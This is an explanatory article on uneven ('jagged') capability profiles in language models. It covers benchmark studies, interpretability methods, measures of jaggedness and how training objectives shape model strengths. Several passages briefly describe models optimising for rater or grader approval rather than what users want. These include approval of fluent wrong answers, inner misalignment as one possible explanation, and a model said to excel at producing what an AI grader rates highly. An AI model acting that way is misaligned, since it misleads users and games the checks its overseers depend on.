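# Uneven capability profiles in AI systems and what they reveal about learned internal mechanisms

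## How language models are trained and what an uneven profile looks like

An AI system has an uneven, or "jagged", capability profile when its strengths and weaknesses across tasks differ markedly from the human pattern. People who can solve competition mathematics can normally also plan a trip to a garage, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can have the first skill without the second. In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI correctly answered five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's top high school students. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) compares this result with the experience of Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka. A few months after the contest, he told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair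 shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk, which would have left the car behind.

In February 2026 a variant with a car wash in place of the repair shop spread from a post on the social network Mastodon. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the man who posted it had tried Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, then ran the question ten times on each of 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one interface. Five models answered "drive" every time, 15 did so only some of the time, and 33 never did. The wrong answers gave similar reasons, that the distance is short and that walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash might require the car to be there, but still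 recommended walking.

Newer models do better on this exact question but still sometimes get it wrong. In one later session on Opper's website, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 all chose driving; in another, GPT-5.5 argued for walking. In Opper's poll of 35 models, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving. The question is now so well known that its answer may be in a model's training text, so new questions of the same type are a better test. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, wrote 100 everyday dilemmas and tested ten models on them, using the versions available in July 2026. Eight of the ten did worst on dilemmas where an object has to be at the destination. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on the car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. Published tests do not seem to cover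 GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, so it is unclear whether the newest systems still fail.

### From text prediction to a chatbot

A language model is a neural network: a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic, with billions of adjustable connection strengths called weights. It works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Developers first train it by next-token prediction. They feed in a stretch of text, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a separate program adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a little more probability. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* has the example of a text that breaks off after "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he": "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one.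 Formally, training lowers the quantity

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. A confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to $L$ and a confident wrong one adds a lot. A situation that never turns up in the training text adds nothing at all, whatever the network would do in it.

A model small enough to examine completely shows some odd consequences of that last point. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small network of the same design as ChatGPT's on nothing but the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The training language had 17 tokens: fifteen tiles, the blank square and a full stop for "solved". Each of the million training sentences gave a scrambled board followed by the moves a fixed algorithm used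 to solve it. On 3,000 new random boards, the trained network reproduced the algorithm's exact moves 2,996 times. But when given a board one move from completion, it played a few moves, tried to shift a tile that could not move, and lost. It also failed on a board that was already solved, and it gave its first missteps a probability above 97%. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none, and these easy puzzles were unfamiliar to the network.

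A network trained only on next-token prediction continues text, which is different from answering a request. To turn it into a chatbot, developers train it further on human feedback. Workers read several responses to the same prompt and pick the best. Developers typically train a second network to predict these preferences, then adjust the model towards responses that the second network scores highly. The training objective, the quantity that training pushes the model to improve, is now approval. Workers usually approve of correct answers, but they can also approve of a wrong answer that is fluent and agreeable.

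Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses an automatic check instead of a human judge. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Metz notes that this suits mathematics and programming but works less well for creative writing, philosophy and some sciences, where good and bad are harder to define.

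Much of this training acts on written reasoning. Current models can write long intermediate text before they answer, and since each token becomes input for the next prediction, they can spread a calculation over many steps. Wunderlich's results only partly support the idea that the car-wash failures come from a lack of such steps. Grok-4-1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But two other reasoning models did poorly: Kimi K2 Thinking was right two times out of ten and Sonar Reasoning Pro never. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, was right every time.

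### Circuits and activation patching

A model's answers don't reveal the computation that produced them, so interpretability researchers study the network's parts directly. The main parts are attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the layers of artificial neurons between them. A circuit is the subset of these components that causally carries out a particular task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads that is tiny by present standards. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The paper traces this behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that one name occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the rest copy the remaining name into the output.

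Activation patching is the experiment that justifies the word "causally". A researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, here the sentence above and a version in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right continuation becomes "John". The researcher stores the internal activity from the first run, then repeats the second run while overwriting the activity of a single head with its stored value. If the output swings back towards "Mary", that head carries information on which the answer depends. Writing $m$ for the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", a common measure of the effect is

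$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{second}}}{m_{\text{first}} - m_{\text{second}}},$$

which is 1 when the one replacement restores the whole preference and 0 when it changes nothing. A value near 0 is weaker evidence than it looks, because components can stand in for one another: when Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that normally copy the name, other heads took over the job. For the car-wash question this work has yet to be done. Li and colleagues measured behaviour only, and they name patching on their question pairs as a natural next step.

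### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

People had noticed before language models existed that the tasks that are hard for machines differ from those that are hard for humans. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless to people because evolution has refined the brain machinery for them over hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning, in his view, evolved recently and so feels hard to people without being especially hard in itself.

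Traces of the pattern remain in 2026. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index describes a leading model that handles graduate-level physics but reads an analogue clock correctly only about half the time, according to Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026). In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four general-purpose models tried to steer a real Toyota Corolla slowly around cones in a parking lot, using camera frames. GPT-6 Astra completed the course on its second attempt, but Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 never got past the halfway point. The car could keep rolling while a model computed its next command, so the test penalises slowness as well as poor judgement.

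*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023) introduced the word "jagged" to the discussion. It reports an experiment that randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. On 18 tasks within GPT-4's abilities, which involved developing and marketing a new product, consultants with the model completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced results that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality. Another task, outside GPT-4's abilities, was a business case in which interview notes changed the meaning of the figures in a spreadsheet, designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it. The two kinds of task looked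 about equally hard to the consultants, and "jagged" describes this mismatch between what people find difficult and what the model can do.

The study measured people using a model, its outside task was a single hand-picked case, and GPT-4 is now outdated. But a more recent test of office work points to the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's general capabilities index.

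Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined the term "jagged intelligence" on social media in 2024. One of his examples was that leading models judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. He contrasted this with humans, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. If that is right, a person's result on one test is a good predictor of their result on another, and a model's result is a weaker predictor, though the size of the difference has to be measured.

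The profile also changes quickly. Many of the weaknesses Karpathy listed are gone, as Metz acknowledges, and Metz's own article is now dated too. In April 2026 he reported that leading systems had failed to master any of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions that untrained people can solve. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under the ARC Prize Foundation's standard conditions, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

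### Ability and performance

A wrong answer does not by itself show that an ability is missing, and we don't assume it does when a person gives one. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky separated what speakers know of their language from what they produce on a given occasion, when memory limits, distraction and slips interfere. Wunderlich had a polling firm put the car wash question to 10,000 people, who saw two buttons and no further context, and 71.5% chose "drive". The other 28.5% surely know that a car has to be present to be washed. They were hurrying, or they half read the question and took it to be about short distances.

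Some evidence suggests that models can be in the same position. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a short instruction to reason in a fixed sequence of steps led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to recommend driving in all 100 trials, and each time it explained that the car must be there. When the same instruction was placed inside longer prompts like those used in commercial products, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one prompt and six of 20 with another. This is only one model and one question, but it rules out the possibility that the model had no way of reaching the answer.

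*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case on a larger scale. The researchers assembled 1,145 requests that rest on an impossible premise and added distracting numbers, such as a plan to ignite a lighter 50 metres under water. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of the requests. The figure is little guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept the items on which a strong model had failed. When they asked again without the misleading framing, the models could often supply the missing common sense. They conclude that the fault lies in elicitation, meaning getting a model to show an ability it has. That conclusion is somewhat generous, because removing the distractions makes the question easier, and the skill at issue was noticing the obstacle unprompted.

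Performance can mislead in the other direction too. "Drive" is also the answer of a model that favours the cautious option whatever the errand. Li and colleagues checked for this by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven models whose weights are public. They recorded $s(d)$, the log-probability of "walk" minus that of "drive" at distance $d$, for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. If the need for the car settled the matter, $s$ would stay below zero for the car wash at every distance. What they found was closer to

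$$s_{\text{wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta,$$

with a roughly constant negative $\delta$: the same curve, pushed some way towards driving. The one model that got the original question right, GPT-OSS-120B, did so because its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away. A correct answer from that model is poor evidence that the location of the car decided anything.

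A failure like the one at the repair shop therefore has three possible explanations. The first is inability: training never produced a mechanism that connects the errand to where the car is, or produced one too weak to affect the answer when a short distance favors walking. The second is objective mismatch, in which the model does well by its training objective but the objective differs from what people want. If raters like brisk, healthy, fuel-saving advice, the model could recommend walking without any gap in its knowledge. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a post by the blogger thezvi, makes a similar complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra, finding that it solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. The third explanation is inner misalignment, in which the model competently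 pursues a goal other than the one its training objective expresses. Nothing known about the repair-shop answer points to inner misalignment, and a single wrong answer could hardly show it, since the explanation requires skill that serves the other goal across many situations.

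## Measuring unevenness

A single question like the one about the car wash can expose a weakness, but it can't show how uneven a model is overall or whether one model is more uneven than another. Researchers need scores on many tasks, on a common scale, to measure that. Raw percentages aren't comparable across tests, because 41% can be poor on one and excellent on another.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose human performance as the common scale. The authors, who work at Google DeepMind, convert a model's score on each task into the number of human standard deviations by which it lies above or below the human average, and then clip extreme values:

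$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's score on task $i$, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the human scores, and $C$ is a limit, for instance 3. Without the limit, one wildly superhuman result could swamp all the others. The jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of the clipped scores over the $N$ tasks, where $\bar{z}'$ is their mean:

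$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i - \bar{z}'\right)^2}$$

$J$ is 0 when a model's scores differ from the human average by the same amount and in the same direction on every task, so a model that is equally bad at every task counts as smooth. $J$ reaches its maximum, $C$, when half the model's scores are at the upper limit and half are at the lower limit.

The paper gives an example with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-problem mathematics contest for strong American high school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids.

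| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mean (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 64.2% (22.8) | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20, so $z = 1.99$ | 41%, so $z = -1.02$ | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25, so $z = 2.29$ | 75%, so $z = 0.47$ | 0.91 |

With two tasks, $J$ is half the distance between the two $z$-scores. Gemini 3 Pro does better than its predecessor on both tests, and its profile is smoother because it improved most where its predecessor was weak. Morris and colleagues call the example illustrative, do not endorse these benchmarks, and leave the measurement of real models to later work.

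### What the index depends on

The choice of human baseline strongly affects $J$. The two columns of the example use different groups of people. Students have to do well in an earlier contest to sit the AIME, while the ARC-AGI-1 figures describe average adults. Most adults would solve few or no AIME problems. If they were the baseline in mathematics too, both Gemini models would presumably hit the limit of 3 there, and $J$ would rise to 2.01 for the older model and 1.26 for the newer one.

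It is also unclear how large $J$ has to be before a model counts as more uneven than a person. Morris and colleagues point out that nobody is equally good at everything, and for that reason they take the average of a group as their baseline. But the average is smoother than almost every member of the group. If people's scores on the $N$ tasks have an average correlation of $\bar{r}$, the expected value of $J^2$ for a randomly chosen person, leaving clipping aside, is

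$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)(1 - \bar{r}).$$

For two tasks that correlate at 0.5, this gives a typical $J$ of about 0.5. Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91 is higher, but by less than a comparison with zero would suggest. A better baseline would be the distribution of $J$ among individual people who had taken all the tests.

The choice of tasks matters just as much. If someone replaced the single mathematics test with nine similar ones on which Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 1.99, and kept the one visual test, $J$ would fall from 1.50 to 0.90, although the model would be the same. Morris and colleagues describe three ways to choose tasks: by the cognitive abilities that psychologists distinguish, by practical skills, or by what people actually use models for. A list of ten to twenty cognitive abilities is manageable, whereas one European catalogue of occupational skills has about 14,000 entries. Whichever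 list they choose, evaluators will find many more tests for some abilities than for others. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) sorts 15,934 papers on language models into 14 ability domains. Reasoning was a direct subject of 21.3% of the papers, but six domains each appeared in fewer than 2%.

Maximum scores also distort $J$. A perfect score corresponds to a $z$ of 2.50 on the AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so a model with perfect scores on both would still have a $J$ of 0.47. Some of the drop in $J$ between the two Gemini models may come from this, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was already within two problems of a perfect AIME score and had room to improve much only on ARC-AGI-1.

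Clipping causes the opposite error, because the index doesn't reflect differences between scores above the limit. If a model scored 4 human standard deviations above average on one task and 40 on another, both values would become 3 and $J$ would be 0. Morris and colleagues concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile, such as the 99.9th, which lies at 3.1 standard deviations. That would make the limit easier to interpret, but differences above it would still be lost. The index seems most useful for comparing successive models on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed baseline, and even then one should look at the individual scores as well.

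### Do abilities rise together?

Another approach, which doesn't involve humans, is to check whether the models that do well on one test also do well on the others. Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that scores on quite different mental tests all correlate positively. He attributed this to a general factor, $g$. A standard way to look for such a factor is principal component analysis, whose first component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers.

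Benchmark scores do show such a pattern. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated nearly as strongly (0.68) as pairs from the same category (0.79). The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this regularity. Epoch AI describes the index as combining many benchmarks into one scale of general capability, which gives an expected score on each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component accounts for about half the variance in scores and that every benchmark has a positive weight in it.

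Other studies put the share higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten common benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed the 96 model configurations on a July 2026 leaderboard that had scores on all 12 of his benchmarks. The mean rank correlation was 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives the usual share for human tests as 40–60%. So on standard benchmarks, one score seems to predict another better among models than among people. This fits poorly with Karpathy's contrast between jagged models and humans whose abilities go together, at least if the contrast is a claim about correlations.

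The strongest contrary evidence comes from *ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 304 models on Chinese-language tasks in 22 dimensions of ability. *ReLE* defines anisotropy, its word for unevenness, as 1 minus the average correlation between dimensions, and reports a value of 0.74, so the average correlation was only 0.26. Rankings also varied with the weight given to general, professional and reasoning tasks. The average model's rank varied by 11.4 places, compared with about 5 on older Chinese benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro came first under balanced weights and twelfth under weights that favoured reasoning. A rerun of 50 models on the full set of questions gave a variation of 10.8 places, so sampling noise explains little of this variation.

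These findings are less far apart than they look. If $N$ tests have an average correlation of $\bar{r}$, the first component accounts for at least

$$\frac{1 + (N-1)\,\bar{r}}{N}$$

of the variance. For Zhu's benchmarks this gives 81%, close to his measured share (the match isn't exact because his 0.79 is a rank correlation). For ReLE's 22 dimensions it gives 29%, whereas 22 unrelated dimensions would give components of about 4.5% each. ReLE's data therefore also imply a general factor, but a much weaker one.

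Much of the remaining gap may come from how finely each study divides up ability. Averaging several narrow tests cancels out what is peculiar to each and keeps what they share. If narrow tests all correlate with one another at 0.26, the averages of two groups of three correlate at 0.51. ReLE's published scores fit this explanation. Its seven broad domains correlate at about 0.6 across commercial models, a figure that can be calculated from the spread of the models' overall scores and the spread of their domain scores.

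The range of models tested also affects how strongly benchmarks correlate. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Two skills that are uncorrelated among models released in the same month will correlate at 0.8 across a longer period if general progress spreads the scores twice as widely as the differences between contemporaries do. Zhu found that release date explains half of the variation in his general factor. When he removed the effect of date, the factor still explained about 60% of the variance the benchmarks share, down from 74.5%.

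A strong general factor doesn't make a profile smooth, because the correlations behind it compare models with one another, while $J$ compares them with people. If every model's $z$-score rose by 2 in mathematics and fell by 2 in vision, all the correlations would stay the same, but the models would be far more jagged by the human standard. A model can therefore outperform others in every domain and still share their weaknesses relative to people.

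The factor also does not show that a single mechanism underlies models' performance across tasks. Krakauer separates the statistical regularity from the claim that a single capacity causes it. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance everywhere. In the "contingent" world, developers work separately on many unrelated abilities because customers want them all. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, borderline significant component, which is higher for models that are relatively good at tasks like operating a computer and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models scored highest on this component, and Anthropic had concentrated on tasks like operating a computer. Krakauer reports that the first component's share fell from 92% for models of 2023 and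 early 2024 to 64% once models trained for long reasoning arrived. This drop would also fit growing specialisation, but the later figure is based on four models, which is far too few to support a conclusion.

### The model and its harness

A score also depends on the software around the model. The harness, the program that runs a model through a test, presents each situation, carries out the model's actions and determines how much of its earlier work the model can still see. Morris and colleagues define their index for the model alone and say that measuring whole systems, with tools and interfaces, could give different profiles.

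A model's score can depend heavily on the harness used to test it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the games of ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The ARC Prize Foundation also tested Astra in a harness that OpenAI designed, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows long. Astra's best score in that harness was 99.9%. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% in OpenAI's.

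OpenAI had reported the same kind of effect for an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol's July scores on the public games as 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's own settings. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but the foundation's results for Astra suggest the same effect.

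The right harness depends on the comparison. The standard harness suits comparisons between companies, and ARC Prize also thinks a truly general system should be able to cope with it. The provider's harness is closer to how people play, because people don't forget their reasoning between moves. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely shared comparison, which TNW itself had published, made this mistake. The comparison set Astra's 99.9% from the provider's harness against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the standard one, where Astra scored 62.7%.

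How Astra's 62.7% should be read again depends on the human baseline. ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, which makes the score look like a weakness. But OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. The score measures how efficiently a player uses moves, and the standard for each level is the median among people who completed it, which excludes everyone who got stuck. Compared with the average tester, Astra's result looks more like a strength, although it comes from a different set of games.

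Even when all models use the same interface, benchmark scores only partly predict how they carry out a long task. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the benchmark profiles of fifteen model services with their behavior in simulated banking support. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Sonnet 5 on knowledge (91.0 to 87.5) and reasoning (70.6 to 66.2), but lower on choosing the right next action (39.7 to 58.4). The study covers only fifteen services and one type of task, but question-and-answer benchmarks can evidently miss weaknesses that appear only when a model has to act.

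### The same question in other words

A benchmark normally asks each question in one wording, but a model that fails on that wording may succeed on another. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the accessibility $A_q$ of each question $q$, which is the probability that the model answers correctly for a wording picked at random from those that preserve the meaning. The researchers generated the rewordings with one model, checked them with others, and tested more than twenty models on six benchmarks. They call a question reliable for a model if it answers every wording correctly, absent if it answers none correctly, and brittle if the result varies.

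For the median model, 55% of questions were brittle on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to popular misconceptions, and 37% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The share was 20–24% on each of two mathematics benchmarks and a tool-use benchmark, and 6% on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions that the models mostly failed in any wording. Rewording had a larger effect than chance variation between attempts. On TruthfulQA, two answers from the small model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 17.2% of the time when the wording changed, compared with 6.6% when it stayed the same.

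Two models with the same average can hide very different patterns. Suppose that one model always answers half the questions correctly and never the other half, while another has an even chance on every question and every wording. Both average 50%. Faghih and colleagues separate such cases by asking how often at least one of $k$ wordings succeeds and how often all of them do:

$$\text{Access@}k = \mathbb{E}_q\left[1-(1-A_q)^k\right], \qquad \text{Reliable@}k = \mathbb{E}_q\left[A_q^k\right].$$

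With $k = 5$, the consistent model gets 50% on both measures, and the erratic one gets 97% and 3%. The erratic model is much better for someone who can check answers and try again, but it would be useless in a pipeline where nobody checks. Differences between real models are smaller, but the two measures still disagreed about which model was better in 53% of pairs with nearly equal averages. For example, GPT-5.4-Mini beat the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B at tool use by 9.6 points when a model had to succeed on all five wordings, but lost by 6.8 points when one success was enough.

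For the models in the study, the recorded result on a single question can be quite misleading. On a median of 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions and 11.3% of MMLU questions, the model succeeded with the benchmark's own wording but failed with most equivalent wordings, or the reverse. These shares may well be lower for the strongest current systems, since most of the models tested are small or mid-sized and several date from 2024.

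## How the training objective shapes the profile

A language model spends most of its training predicting text from the internet, so it should do best at things that appear often in that text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (autoregression is next-token prediction), McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested predictions from this idea on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The approach comes from biology, where the problem an animal evolved to solve is a good guide to its abilities. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds a year, does better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored food.

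The paper predicts that a model will do better when the task is common in text, when the correct output is probable as text and, to a smaller degree, when the input is probable. A common task gives the network more practice. The effect of the output is less obvious, and the paper derives it from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \, P(\text{output}).$$

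$P(\text{output})$ is the probability of the output as a piece of text, regardless of the input. It should not affect the answer in a task with only one right answer, because $P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})$ is then zero for every wrong answer. But a network that has learned the task imperfectly assigns wrong answers a small nonzero $P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})$, so it can produce a wrong answer if that answer is common enough as text.

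When GPT-4 decoded a sentence that should have read "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", it wrote "own" instead of "owl". Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the network gives the coded word a probability of 0.9 if the original was "owl" and 0.02 if it was "own", and that "own" is a thousand times more likely than "owl" at the end of such a sentence. The odds in favour of "own" are then $0.02 \times 1000 / 0.9$, or about 22 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

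Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Li and colleagues' car-wash result is also a sum, of a preference that depends on distance and a constant. We would expect this resemblance if the preference for walking came from word statistics, but it doesn't prove that the preference does.

### The shift-cipher test

A shift cipher moves every letter forward in the alphabet by a fixed number of places. With a shift of 1, "how" becomes "ipx". There are 25 possible shifts, and someone who can undo one can undo them all. Some shifts appear in text much more often than others. In C4, a large collection of web text, the three most common are 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the natural choice for explaining the idea, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers.

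McCoy and colleagues gave the models 100 ordinary sentences in each shift cipher, along with the shift and one solved example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% with every other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2. Complexity can't explain why a model handles shifts of 1 and 3 but not 2. The fact that models process text as tokens instead of letters can't alone explain it either, since GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of a list of 1,000 words correctly.

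GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order but 32% in reverse alphabetical order, which is about 150 times rarer in C4. Sorting backwards isn't hard in itself, because in a control with numbers, GPT-4 scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order, which C4 mentions about equally often.

To isolate the effect of output probability, the researchers kept the shift at 13 and made the hidden sentences less probable, first by swapping in unlikely words and then by shuffling the word order. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% to 13%. With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, it turned a sentence about a doctor of humanities into "To be or not to be, that is the question". This also fits the formula, because when the network can extract almost nothing from the input, $P(\text{output})$ alone determines the answer, and famous quotations are very probable text.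 Input probability had a weaker effect. When GPT-4 encoded sentences with a shift of 13, its accuracy was 21% for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones.

A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may differ from C4, since 13 appears mostly on forums and the other two mostly in explanations of ciphers. This is plausible, because coded spoilers usually appear without their solutions, so a network probably learns little about decoding from them. But the explanation was made after the fact, and it means that how often a task occurs is not enough to predict accuracy.

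### Reasoning models

GPT-4 is long outdated, and the paper claimed only that rare cases are harder for such models, not impossible. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Most of the gap between common and rare tasks disappeared. GPT-4 had correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time and from the second letters 3% of the time, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%.

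The gap between common and rare tasks came back when the tasks became harder. Given lists in which every word began with "i", o1 sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded ordinary sentences about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12, but with less probable sentences it did worse on 12, the rarer shift. Output probability also still had a large effect, with accuracy on ciphers ranging from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable. Even where o1 was equally accurate on a common and a rare task, it sometimes needed far more reasoning tokens for the rare one.

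McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations for the bias towards probable text. It may arise whenever a model generates text, including its reasoning, or a reasoning model may favour lines of thought that end in plausible-looking answers. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports a case that fits the second explanation. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, decoded a shift cipher successfully, but its reasoning repeatedly treated the answer as doubtful because it "does not make sense in English". On an encoding task with a shift of 3, R1 wrote out correct intermediate steps and then gave a wrong final answer. The bias explains that error less well, because R1 had already done the work.

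*CipherBank* (2025) tested harder ciphers. On two of them, including the Vigenère cipher (where the shift changes from letter to letter), all the models often got names wrong and made reasoning errors. McCoy and colleagues would predict the errors on names, because context rarely reveals a name. These models are also old now. A current model that can run code can decode any shift cipher with a few lines of Python, so the remaining question is whether the bias affects tasks that nobody can write a program for.

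### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards adds peaks to the profile that text prediction alone would not produce. In *Verifiability*, a post that Willison (2025) quoted, Karpathy argues that conventional programming automates what people can specify, while training automates what they can verify. A task is verifiable, in his account, if a model can start afresh, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each one. Mathematics and programming meet all three conditions, and he thinks this is why models have improved so quickly at them. For other tasks, developers have to hope that skills generalise or rely on imitation, which he considers weaker.

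The arithmetic of a common training method shows what such practice requires. The model makes, say, 16 attempts at a problem, and the checker gives each attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage, which in the simplest version is

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the 16. If two attempts succeed, each gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failure gets $-0.125$. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A checker is therefore not enough by itself, because the model also needs problems that it solves at least occasionally.

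Someone also has to build the training environment, meaning the tasks and the program that checks them. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, an account of a talk Karpathy gave in 2026, Dubach writes that verifiable domains attract these environments and so see the steepest gains. A summary of the talk reposted by xskill, apparently Karpathy's own, gives two causes of jaggedness: verifiability and how much attention laboratories give a domain. On this view, a task can be fully checkable and still lag because no laboratory has worked on it. Claude models' relative strength at operating a computer, which Anthropic had made a priority, fits this explanation.

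### Transfer to domains without rewards

The unevenness this training produces depends on how much gains in one skill carry over to others. If practice in mathematics also improved legal analysis and conversation, the model's capabilities would rise more or less evenly. Laboratories don't publish their training mixes, so the best evidence comes from researchers who train small open models themselves.

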